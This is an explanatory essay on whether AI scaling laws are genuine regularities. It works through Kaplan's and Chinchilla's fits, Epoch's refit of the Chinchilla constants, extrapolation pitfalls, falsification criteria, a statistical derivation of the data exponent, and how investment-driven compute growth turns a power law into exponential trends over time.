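# Whether AI scaling laws are regularities, and how investment and adoption produce exponential growth

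## The dispute and the two curves behind it

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and people now use them to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. They have improved quickly for years. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capabilities index. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Anyone forecasting AI has to decide whether these trends will continue.

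One answer is that it will, because performance depends on resources in a law-like way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued this in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". He also argued that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more to society than the step before, and so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

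The other answer is that the growth comes from a burst of spending that will level off. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended a version of it in 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They call the regularity striking, but object that it covers only how well a model predicts the next word and that nobody has a comparable law for the abilities users care about. They add that no exponential trend lasts forever and that a trendline doesn't show when it is about to end. Makers of computer processors raised clock speeds for decades, then stopped in the 2000s because they decided that faster clocks cost too much and helped too little. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of scaling left, or none, and that which one it is would be "ultimately a business decision".

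The "or none" now looks wrong. If training compute has kept to Epoch AI's average rate, it has grown by another factor of about 45 since mid-2024. That growth also uses up most of their couple of orders of magnitude, and doubts remain. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (November 2026) relays the conclusion of Stanford University's long-running study of AI that scaling is hitting limits. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but also reports the doubts of Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, two of the field's best-known researchers. Altman himself may have changed his view. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes him betting on a new design as important as the transformer, the type of network behind today's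 language models. Marcus, a long-standing critic, reads this as a retreat, but the quote is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a person can want a better design while the present one still improves with scale.

Much of this argument runs together two different curves, because people use the word "scaling" for both.

The first curve plots a model's prediction error against the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation. A fitted relation of this kind is called a scaling law, and it does not include time. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) likewise describes the classical law as relating a change in error to a change in compute,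 and adds time in a separate extension built from repeated doublings of efficiency.

The second curve is a time trend, which plots resources against calendar time. "Fivefold a year since 2020" is an example. It describes what companies bought and built, and does not include model error. Altman's remark about the logarithm of resources refers to the scaling law, while his remark about investment and Narayanan and Kapoor's "business decision" refer to the time trend.

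### The terms, with numbers

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in twenty gives 3.0. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. That 20 is the model's perplexity, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor object to. Text is not fully predictable, since a phrase like "my sister's name is" has many good continuations. The loss that would therefore remain with any amount of data, model size or compute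 is called the irreducible loss.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is the model's size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter per token. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations by this rule. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model that had used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Loss therefore depends on more than total compute, and a law that relates the two assumes that the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data.

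A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling a model's parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, whatever the model's initial size. For well-allocated compute, they found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 3.00 then falls to 2.67 after one tenfold increase, 2.38 after two and 2.12 after three, with each increase reducing the loss by slightly less than the one before.

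The general form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it for compute, data or size, includes the irreducible loss as a floor:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-a}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the floor, $A$ is a constant and $a$ is the exponent. Subtracting the floor and putting both axes on a logarithmic scale turns the curve into a straight line with slope $-a$. The same work treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a theorem, because the slope can differ between ranges of scale.

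Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period of time. Compute that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year reaches 5, then 25, then 125. Exponential growth is easy to confuse with a power law because both involve fixed factors, but its horizontal axis shows time, while a scaling law's shows resources.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Epidemics are the textbook example. In a town of 1,000 people where the number of infections at first doubles every week, the logistic curve gives weekly totals of 10, 20, 39, 75, 139, 244, 393, 564 and 721, and continues towards 1,000. Plain doubling would start with 10, 20, 40 and 80, and with any noise in the counts nobody could tell the two curves apart at that stage. The logistic curve is steepest at 500, its inflection point. Narayanan and Kapoor are surely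 right that growth in compute has to bend like this at some point. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that the bend need not come just when somebody analyses the trend.

### Combining the curves

Leave out the floor for now, as Kaplan and colleagues did in their basic fits. Loss is then proportional to $C^{-a}$. Suppose also that compute grows exponentially, $C = C_0 e^{gt}$, where $t$ is time in years and $g$ is the growth rate. Putting the second expression into the first gives

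$$L(t) = L_0\, e^{-a g t}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the start. Loss falls exponentially in time, at a rate equal to the exponent of the scaling law times the growth rate of compute. The exponent $a$ comes from how the models respond to resources, and $g$ comes from how fast people supply them.

If compute grows fivefold a year, $g$ is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. With $a$ = 0.05, the product is 0.080, and loss falls by about 7.7% a year. If compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, $g$ is 0.34, the product is 0.017, and loss falls by about 1.7% a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and 5 divided by 3.5 is about 1.4, so the second case very roughly represents what would happen if budgets stopped growing and everything else continued as before.

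| Growth of compute per year | Compute after 5 years | Fall in loss per year | Loss after 5 years, from 3.00 | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3,125× | 7.7% | 2.01 | 8.6 |
| 1.4× | 5.4× | 1.7% | 2.76 | 41 |
| none | 1× | 0% | 3.00 | never |

All three rows use the same scaling law and differ only in the supply of compute. In the last row, the loss stays constant even though the law still holds. In the first two rows, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰, since the exponent is one twentieth), and only the time people take to supply it differs.

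If part of the loss is irreducible, the yearly percentage applies only to the loss above that floor. Kaplan and colleagues made a very rough guess of 1.7 for the irreducible loss of English text in their setup. If 1.7 of a loss of 3.00 were irreducible, a year of fivefold growth in compute would lower the loss to 2.90 instead of 2.77. This somewhat overstates the difference, because a fit that includes a floor usually has a steeper exponent for the part above it. In the long run, though, the loss levels off at the floor no matter how fast compute grows, so the "years to halve" in the table may describe something that can never happen.

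The equation also leaves out better methods, which lower the loss for the same compute. A simple way to include them is to count efficiency gains as extra compute, which raises $g$.

The resources put into AI are growing explosively, but neither the 7.7% nor the 1.7% looks much like the explosive growth people have in mind when they call AI progress exponential. If one measures progress by the logarithm of resources, as Altman does, exponentially growing resources produce a straight line over time. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, but part of that rise came from a change of method, not just from the scaling law. The pace of 14 points a year dates from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that ability gained only 6 points a year.

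Only the product of $a$ and $g$ appears in the equation, so a forecaster cannot separate the two using only a chart of loss against years. An exponent of 0.05 with compute growing fivefold a year gives the same curve as an exponent of 0.10 with compute growing 2.24-fold. The same steady decline could come from a shallow law with heavy spending or a steep law with modest spending, and the two cases would develop quite differently if funding ran short.

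A slowdown in the decline of loss can likewise have two causes. Companies may have stopped increasing their spending, or extra compute may have stopped helping as much as it used to. These look alike when loss is plotted against time, but plotting it against compute distinguishes them. If only the spending has slowed, new models still fall on the old curve, but closer together than before. If the scaling law has failed, they fall above the curve even though compute is growing on schedule.

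"Is it a law or a decision?" is two questions, and a yes to one does not imply a no to the other. The scaling law could hold for another factor of a million even if investors lose patience next year, and investors could keep paying for some time after the law has broken down.

### The judgements to make, in order

A reader interpreting a growth curve has to settle several questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Someone who starts by fitting an S-curve to a chart of AI capabilities has already assumed answers to the first three.

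1. Does loss follow a power law over the range of compute in question, and is there any reason, beyond the good fit so far, to expect the same beyond that range?
2. Does the curve show loss at all? Many charts show test scores, the length of task that a system can complete, or revenue, and each of these needs its own link to loss or to compute.
3. How fast did compute grow, and how much of that growth came from people choosing to spend more, as opposed to cheaper chips and better methods?
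4. Does the spending rest on adoption that is still in the early, nearly exponential part of an S-curve? If so, can the AI data or the record of earlier technologies give any idea of when it will bend?
5. If spending slows, how much progress would the remaining growth in compute and efficiency still deliver?

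## Testing whether loss follows a power law

Researchers can test the scaling law for loss without charting progress over calendar time. They fix the text, the type of network, the training method and the way they measure loss, all of which would otherwise change from year to year. They then train several models of different sizes, fit a power law to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. After recording the prediction, they train the larger model and compare its loss with the prediction.

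A formula with several adjustable constants will pass close to almost any set of smoothly falling points, so a good match to the models used to set those constants is fairly weak evidence that loss follows a power law. Correctly predicting the loss of a model that costs a hundred times more to train is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to do by luck.

The same design answers the objection that AI improved just because people built bigger models. People did build bigger models, and their spending explains which sizes exist, but not the loss at each size. The experimenter chooses the number of parameters and the amount of text, as someone testing a spring chooses the weights to hang on it, and then measures the loss. Doubling the size could have halved the loss, done nothing, or reduced it by a different fraction each time. If each doubling reduces the loss by the same fraction,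 and a larger model then has the loss predicted from the curve, spending can't explain that pattern.

A researcher's tuning choices can still affect the result. Training has many settings besides size, such as the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters), and good settings lower the loss. If researchers tune their large models more carefully than their small ones, part of the slope comes from the extra tuning.

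### The experiments of 2017, 2020 and 2022

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu ran an early version of this experiment, reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They shuffled a dataset and cut it into subsets, starting at around 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubling each time. For each subset they searched for the best model size, then measured the model's error on examples outside all the subsets. They repeated this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theorists had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs reduced error at every dataset size but did not change the exponent.

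Their translation results show how much an exponent depends on the set-up. With a network of fixed size, the error flattened as the network ran out of capacity, so they had to add a constant to the formula. The part of the error above that constant fell with an exponent of 0.30 or 0.36, depending on the network. When they chose the best network for each amount of data, the exponent was about 0.13. These figures are for the share of tokens the network got wrong, a cruder measure than loss. They expected any such curve to have three parts: at first the model has too little data to do better than guess, then the error follows a power law, and finally it reaches a floor.

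Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with transformers and web text, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for well-allocated compute. Each applies only when the other resources aren't limiting the model. Some of their other results make it less likely that the power-law fits are an accident. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, and the loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with the loss on the web text used for training. They acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of these laws, which made it hard to judge where the laws could be trusted.

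Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models in 2022, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a separate term for each resource:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

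For Chinchilla, $N$ is 70 billion and $D$ is 1.4 trillion. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term falls to 0.052 but the data term rises to 0.251, and the total is 1.99. By this formula, Gopher had too little training text, and making it larger could have lowered its loss by at most 0.052.

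### Why the 2022 paper overturned the 2020 advice

The two papers differ considerably on how developers should divide extra compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which implies that the same developer should make both the model and the dataset roughly three times larger.

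"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule for choosing model size against the 2020 rule. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule recommended about 4.7 billion parameters and the new rule about 2.9 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. They also ran the test at a far larger scale, using Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times the 3 × 10²¹ operations that one of their three methods had gone up to. They predicted that the best model for this budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The researchers acknowledged that some of that lead may come from test passages that had slipped into Chinchilla's larger training set.

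This is close to the ideal test, but it only tests whether the formula predicts which model would be better. A formula can do that and still get the size of the gap wrong. They also pointed out that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none in between.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's error mainly to how it set the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate during training, and a run that stops before the rate has come down ends with a higher loss than a run planned for that length. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models, so losses measured partway through made short training look worse than it was. This biased the results towards large models over more data. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

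*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Porian and colleagues (2024) later attributed the disagreement to small differences in method: whether to count the computation in the network's last layer, how long to warm up the learning rate at the start, and whether to tune settings separately at each scale. That list doesn't include the gradual lowering of the learning rate, so the cause isn't fully settled.

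The last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, holds most of the parameters in a small model. One of the small networks in the 2020 study had two layers of width 128, or about 390,000 parameters by the study's count, which leaves out the last layer. That layer has 128 parameters for each of 50,257 tokens, or 6.4 million in total, 16 times as many. In the billion-parameter models, the last layer adds only about 5%. Leaving it out therefore understates compute by a lot for small models but hardly at all for large ones.

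This disagreement is very weak evidence against the claim that loss falls smoothly with scale. Both teams found that it does, but they disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The best split is hard to measure because loss hardly changes near it. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. An experiment can therefore get the relation between loss and compute nearly right while misestimating the best model size, and a small error in the exponent makes the predicted size less accurate with every tenfold increase in the budget.

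The 2020 compute law was meant to describe the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, but two years later another team found a training method that achieved lower loss with the same compute. This is evidence against treating the law as a limit set by nature, since the curve depends partly on the training method.

The 2020 paper contained a hint of the problem. If data grew as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues advised, the loss of a model limited by its data would fall with compute at an exponent of only about 0.03, but their compute law had an exponent of 0.050. Both couldn't hold forever, so they predicted a breakdown at around 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla were each trained with a little under 6 × 10²³ operations, which is within that range. If data instead grows as the square root of compute, as the 2022 paper advises, the data-limited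 exponent is half of 0.095, or 0.048, which nearly matches the compute law. The predicted breakdown therefore seems to have come mostly from the advice to increase data too slowly.

### Refitting the formula

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the constants in the 2022 formula. The original team hadn't released its raw data, so the Epoch team recovered 245 runs from a published chart. They read each model's size and compute from the position of a dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. They excluded five runs with extremely little data for their model size and fitted the same formula to the other 240, which gave $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

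Two mistakes explain the difference. In the 2022 paper, the original team rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.92. More seriously, the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them. The team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

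The corrected constants resolve an oddity in the original paper. Its published formula implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20, in line with its other two methods. The refit gives about 20 as well. The formula survived the replication, then, and came out more consistent than before. The constants did not survive, and the difference grows as one extrapolates:

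| Model | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Both columns use the same formula and, as far as the replicators could recover them, the same experiments. They give nearly the same loss for models that exist. After another hundredfold increase in compute, the published constants give a loss slightly below the lowest possible under the refit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which refits the same reconstructed runs, reports that the largest model has 16.2 billion parameters and the longest run used 318 billion tokens. The third row assumes more than 40 times as many of each, so its second decimal is not very reliable.

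Other teams have confirmed the broad advice to increase model size and training data together. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two of these teams, one of which found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2022 result holds up under sizable perturbations, citing *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). In a paper on whether the scaling hypothesis is falsifiable, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that the trend in loss continued for models much larger than Chinchilla.

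### How the test can mislead

The usual evidence for a power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and over a short range that is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2022 formula can illustrate this. With unlimited data, only the floor and the size term remain, and the published constants give:

| Parameters | Loss | Apparent exponent up to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.46 | 0.081 |
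| 1 billion | 2.04 | 0.043 |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 0.021 |
| 100 billion | 1.76 | |

The right-hand column is the slope on a plot of the whole loss, without the floor subtracted. It roughly halves at every step, so the plot bends. But a researcher who has only models between 100 million and 1 billion parameters might draw a straight line through the two ends of that range. In the middle, the line misses the true curve by 0.03. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by 0.02, so she could easily mistake the bend for noise. Extended to 100 billion parameters, her line predicts a loss of 1.41, which is well below the floor. The true curve gives 1.76.

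The 0.081 in the first row is close to the 0.076 that the 2020 study found for model size using a formula without a floor. The texts and vocabularies differ, so some of the agreement is probably coincidence. Still, the comparison shows how exponents as far apart as 0.076 and 0.34 can describe fairly similar models.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a real bend in their 2022 data. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, each line gave a different best model size for large compute budgets. They left the curvature out of their formula and warned that they might still be overestimating how large the best models should be.

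Kricheli and colleagues study a less obvious problem with range. Many teams train every model in a series with the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20, because that is the recommended ratio. Size and data then always rise together, so the fit can't separate their effects on the loss.

If both exponents are 0.34 and every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the data term becomes $B/(20N)^{0.34}$, or $0.361\,B/N^{0.34}$, and the loss above the floor is $(A + 0.361B)/N^{0.34}$. The loss then depends on $A$ and $B$ only through the sum $A + 0.361B$. This sum is 544 for both $A = 400$, $B = 400$ and $A = 200$, $B = 954$, so no number of models trained at this ratio can distinguish the two pairs. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair puts the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters 0.41 above the floor, and the second puts it 0.31 above.

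In practice the two exponents are close but not equal, so the data contain only a little information for separating the terms. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the fit's sensitivity to small errors (its condition number) grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. They also derive a check that researchers can apply before training any models, based on how widely the planned ratios of tokens to parameters are spread. Of 24 published designs they examined, 13 failed. The 2022 study passed comfortably, with 151 different ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. In Kricheli and colleagues' own experiments, fits to series with well-spread ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons.

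Those experiments used models of only 5 to 77 million parameters, and most of the designs that failed did so by less than a factor of four. The authors describe the typical failure as a poorly determined split between size and data, and don't call the fits unusable. A forecast for a larger model may well be accurate at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But developers have moved far from that ratio, because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run. In the table in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B has about 1,875 tokens per parameter. A law fitted only at 20 is of little use for predicting such a model's loss, and even the 2022 data go no higher than 341.

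A researcher can also make a law look better by choosing the formula after seeing the results. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts because this gave a cleaner trend, and left single-layer networks out of their compute fit. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fitting rule that gives little weight to outlying runs, because a more ordinary setting had predicted their larger held-out runs poorly. These choices are all sensible, but a run that helped to choose the formula can't also be an independent test of it. At least one of the choices also had a drawback, since leaving out the vocabulary table is closely tied to the last-layer problem that Porian and colleagues identified.

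A close fit is weaker evidence when the formula is flexible. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that can include any number of bends, each with its own constants for position, sharpness and change of slope. With no bends, it is a plain power law. Such a formula could fit almost any set of past results, so the right test is how well it predicts points held back from the fitting. The paper uses this test and reports considerably more accurate predictions than older formulas give. Its cases include test scores and badly chosen training settings, where plain power laws often fail, so the result doesn't show that loss itself bends in well-run training. Even a flexible formula can't locate a bend that begins beyond the largest model in the data.

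### What would falsify the law

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the claim about loss could easily be refuted, because it fails if loss stops falling as compute grows. They find the claim uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. Whether it does is a separate question, because average loss can fall smoothly while performance on individual tasks plateaus or gets worse, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

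Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that the power law can be refuted, but their criterion needs to be more precise. Every version of the law with a floor predicts that loss will eventually flatten, so flattening near the predicted floor supports the law. Loss that flattens early, well above that floor, is evidence against it. Their version of the claim also requires an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, and the 0.050 that the 2020 study found for compute is already too low.

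Suppose a laboratory trains a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, on fresh text of the same kind. The refit predicts a loss of 1.89. If the result is 1.85 or 1.93, the fitted constants are probably wrong, as the published ones were, but a new fit may correct them, so a single miss of that size doesn't refute the power law. If several carefully tuned models between Chinchilla's size and this one all end at about 1.97, the loss the refit gives for Chinchilla itself, then extra scale has stopped helping and the power law has failed in that range. The law would also fail, more gradually, if each new model's loss were above the curve fitted to all the smaller models, by a margin that grew with scale and that better tuning didn't remove.

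Some disappointing results wouldn't be evidence against a power law. A single bad run may come from a software fault. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one full pass through the data, so a developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old is outside the conditions they tested. Changing the vocabulary or the training text alters the constants. Each of these exceptions is reasonable, but if a defender can bring them up after every failure, no result can refute the power law. The forecaster therefore has to state the formula, the constants, the training method and the acceptable error before the large run starts.

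## Whether there is a reason for the power law

A forecaster who uses the formula to predict the result of a large training run still has to decide how far beyond the tested models to trust it. An explanation of why loss follows a power law would help, because it would give some idea of where the power law should stop holding.

### What would make it a law

Kepler announced in 1619 that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun, which is a power law with an exponent of 3/2. He found it in tables of observations and didn't know why it held. Newton later derived it from gravity. Unlike the tables, his derivation gives the period a planet would have at a distance where none exists, and shows that Jupiter's moons must follow the same exponent with a different constant, because the constant depends on the mass at the centre.

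Boyle's law has a similar history. Under this law, a gas at constant temperature halves in volume when the pressure doubles. Physicists later explained it by the motion of molecules, and the same explanation shows where the law fails. At high pressure the molecules take up a noticeable share of the volume, and they attract one another.

To be a law in this sense, a regularity has to fit the data well and support "what if" claims, such as what the loss would have been with twice the text. It also needs a stated domain, and it should follow from something more basic.

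In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare neural scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which researchers discovered before they could explain them. They write that "we still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. They take the predictability of loss as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists, and they expect any theory of learning to break down outside some range of conditions.

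The comparison is a bit flattering, since Kepler's and Boyle's regularities are famous partly because they were later explained. The Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, made two successful predictions beyond its original data, but that was not enough to make it a law. Uranus and Ceres, the largest asteroid, were both found close to where the formula put them, but Neptune, found later, was far off. The rule still has no accepted explanation.

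Some researchers think the scaling law is only a useful rule of thumb. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, calls it an interesting but misinterpreted heuristic, and argues that present neural networks can't reach general intelligence at any scale. This argument is mainly about what intelligence requires. Loss could keep falling along the curve even if the argument were entirely correct, so it is only weak evidence about whether the curve is a law.

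The better case for the heuristic view comes from researchers who fit these curves. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size in the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. The average squared error was about a sixth of the standard formula's. They acknowledge that more constants always improve a fit, but the fitted data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the standard formula assumes a single value for all model sizes. A general-purpose regression with no power law built in also predicted held-out runs with roughly half the error. They conclude that the standard formula has no theoretical basis.

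Barkeshli and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt, because the curve depends on the training method. Small models often do badly because training fails to find good parameters, even though they exist. They suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if models of every size were trained with the best possible algorithm.

### Deriving the exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried to explain one part of the law, the fall in loss with more training text when neither model size nor compute is the limit. They propose that more text lets a model use words further back when predicting the next one.

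To predict a token from one $n$ positions earlier, a model needs evidence that the two are related, and in a finite text, chance alone can produce what looks like a relation. Suppose "doctor" and "hospital" each make up one token in a thousand. If they were unrelated, "hospital" would appear exactly 20 positions after "doctor" about once per million tokens. Suppose the true rate is three per million. In a million tokens of training text, a count of three could easily be luck. In a hundred million tokens, the count would be about 300 instead of the 100 or so expected by chance, and that difference is too large to put down to luck.

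Cagnetta and colleagues summarise the strength of such relations over all pairs of tokens in a single number for each distance (the largest singular value of the matrix of excess co-occurrences). They assume that this strength falls with distance as $n^{-\beta}$. This $\beta$ describes the text, and is not the $\beta$ of the Chinchilla formula. The sampling noise in a text of $D$ tokens falls as $D^{-1/2}$. A relation is usable when it is stronger than the noise, so the longest usable distance $n^*$ is where the two are equal:

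$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The next step concerns what the extra context is worth. Let $H_n$ be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous $n$ tokens, measured in the same units as loss. It falls as $n$ grows, towards the irreducible loss $H_\infty$. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches this floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. If a model uses everything within its usable distance well, its loss is about $H_{n^*}$, and substituting the expression for $n^*$ gives

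$$L(D) - H_\infty \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} \;\propto\; D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

So the data exponent should be $\gamma/(2\beta)$. Both numbers describe the text, and neither comes from fitting the curve of loss against data.

They measured $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They estimated $\beta$ by counting co-occurrences. Counting doesn't work for $\gamma$ because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with length, so they trained models and recorded the loss at each position in the context.

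| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and cut the loss above the floor by about 35%. For WikiText, it should make the context 3.4 times longer and cut the loss above the floor by about 28%.

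They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on increasingly large portions of each text and fitted the exponent to the results. The 95% interval of the observed exponent overlapped the predicted range for all eight points on WikiText, and for fits using up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories. They expected the largest datasets to depart from the prediction because their usable context approaches the maximum the model can accept.

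A stricter test compares the loss curves for each context length. These differ considerably because a model needs more text before distant tokens become useful. According to the theory, the curves should coincide once one divides the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplies the loss by $n^{\gamma}$, and they mostly do. For TinyStories, the match visibly worsens when $\beta$ is outside its error range. The exception is the LLaMA-style model, whose curves line up best with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7. A value of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185, although Cagnetta and colleagues report that this model's overall loss still fits the original prediction.

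I think the method is only partly circular. Although $\gamma$ also comes from trained models, measuring one model's loss at different positions is different from measuring the average loss of many models. Cagnetta and colleagues also got matching curves from Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and from a method based on counting phrases.

 

This explanation depends mainly on the assumption of fast learning, which is that a model masters everything within its usable context quickly enough that its remaining errors come from lacking more distant words. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this for contexts of up to 12 tokens in one model and found that errors at those context lengths shrank faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks. In artificial languages, some convolutional networks (a design that applies the same small filter at every position) learn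 from less data than this account allows, so the exponent isn't a strict limit set by the text.

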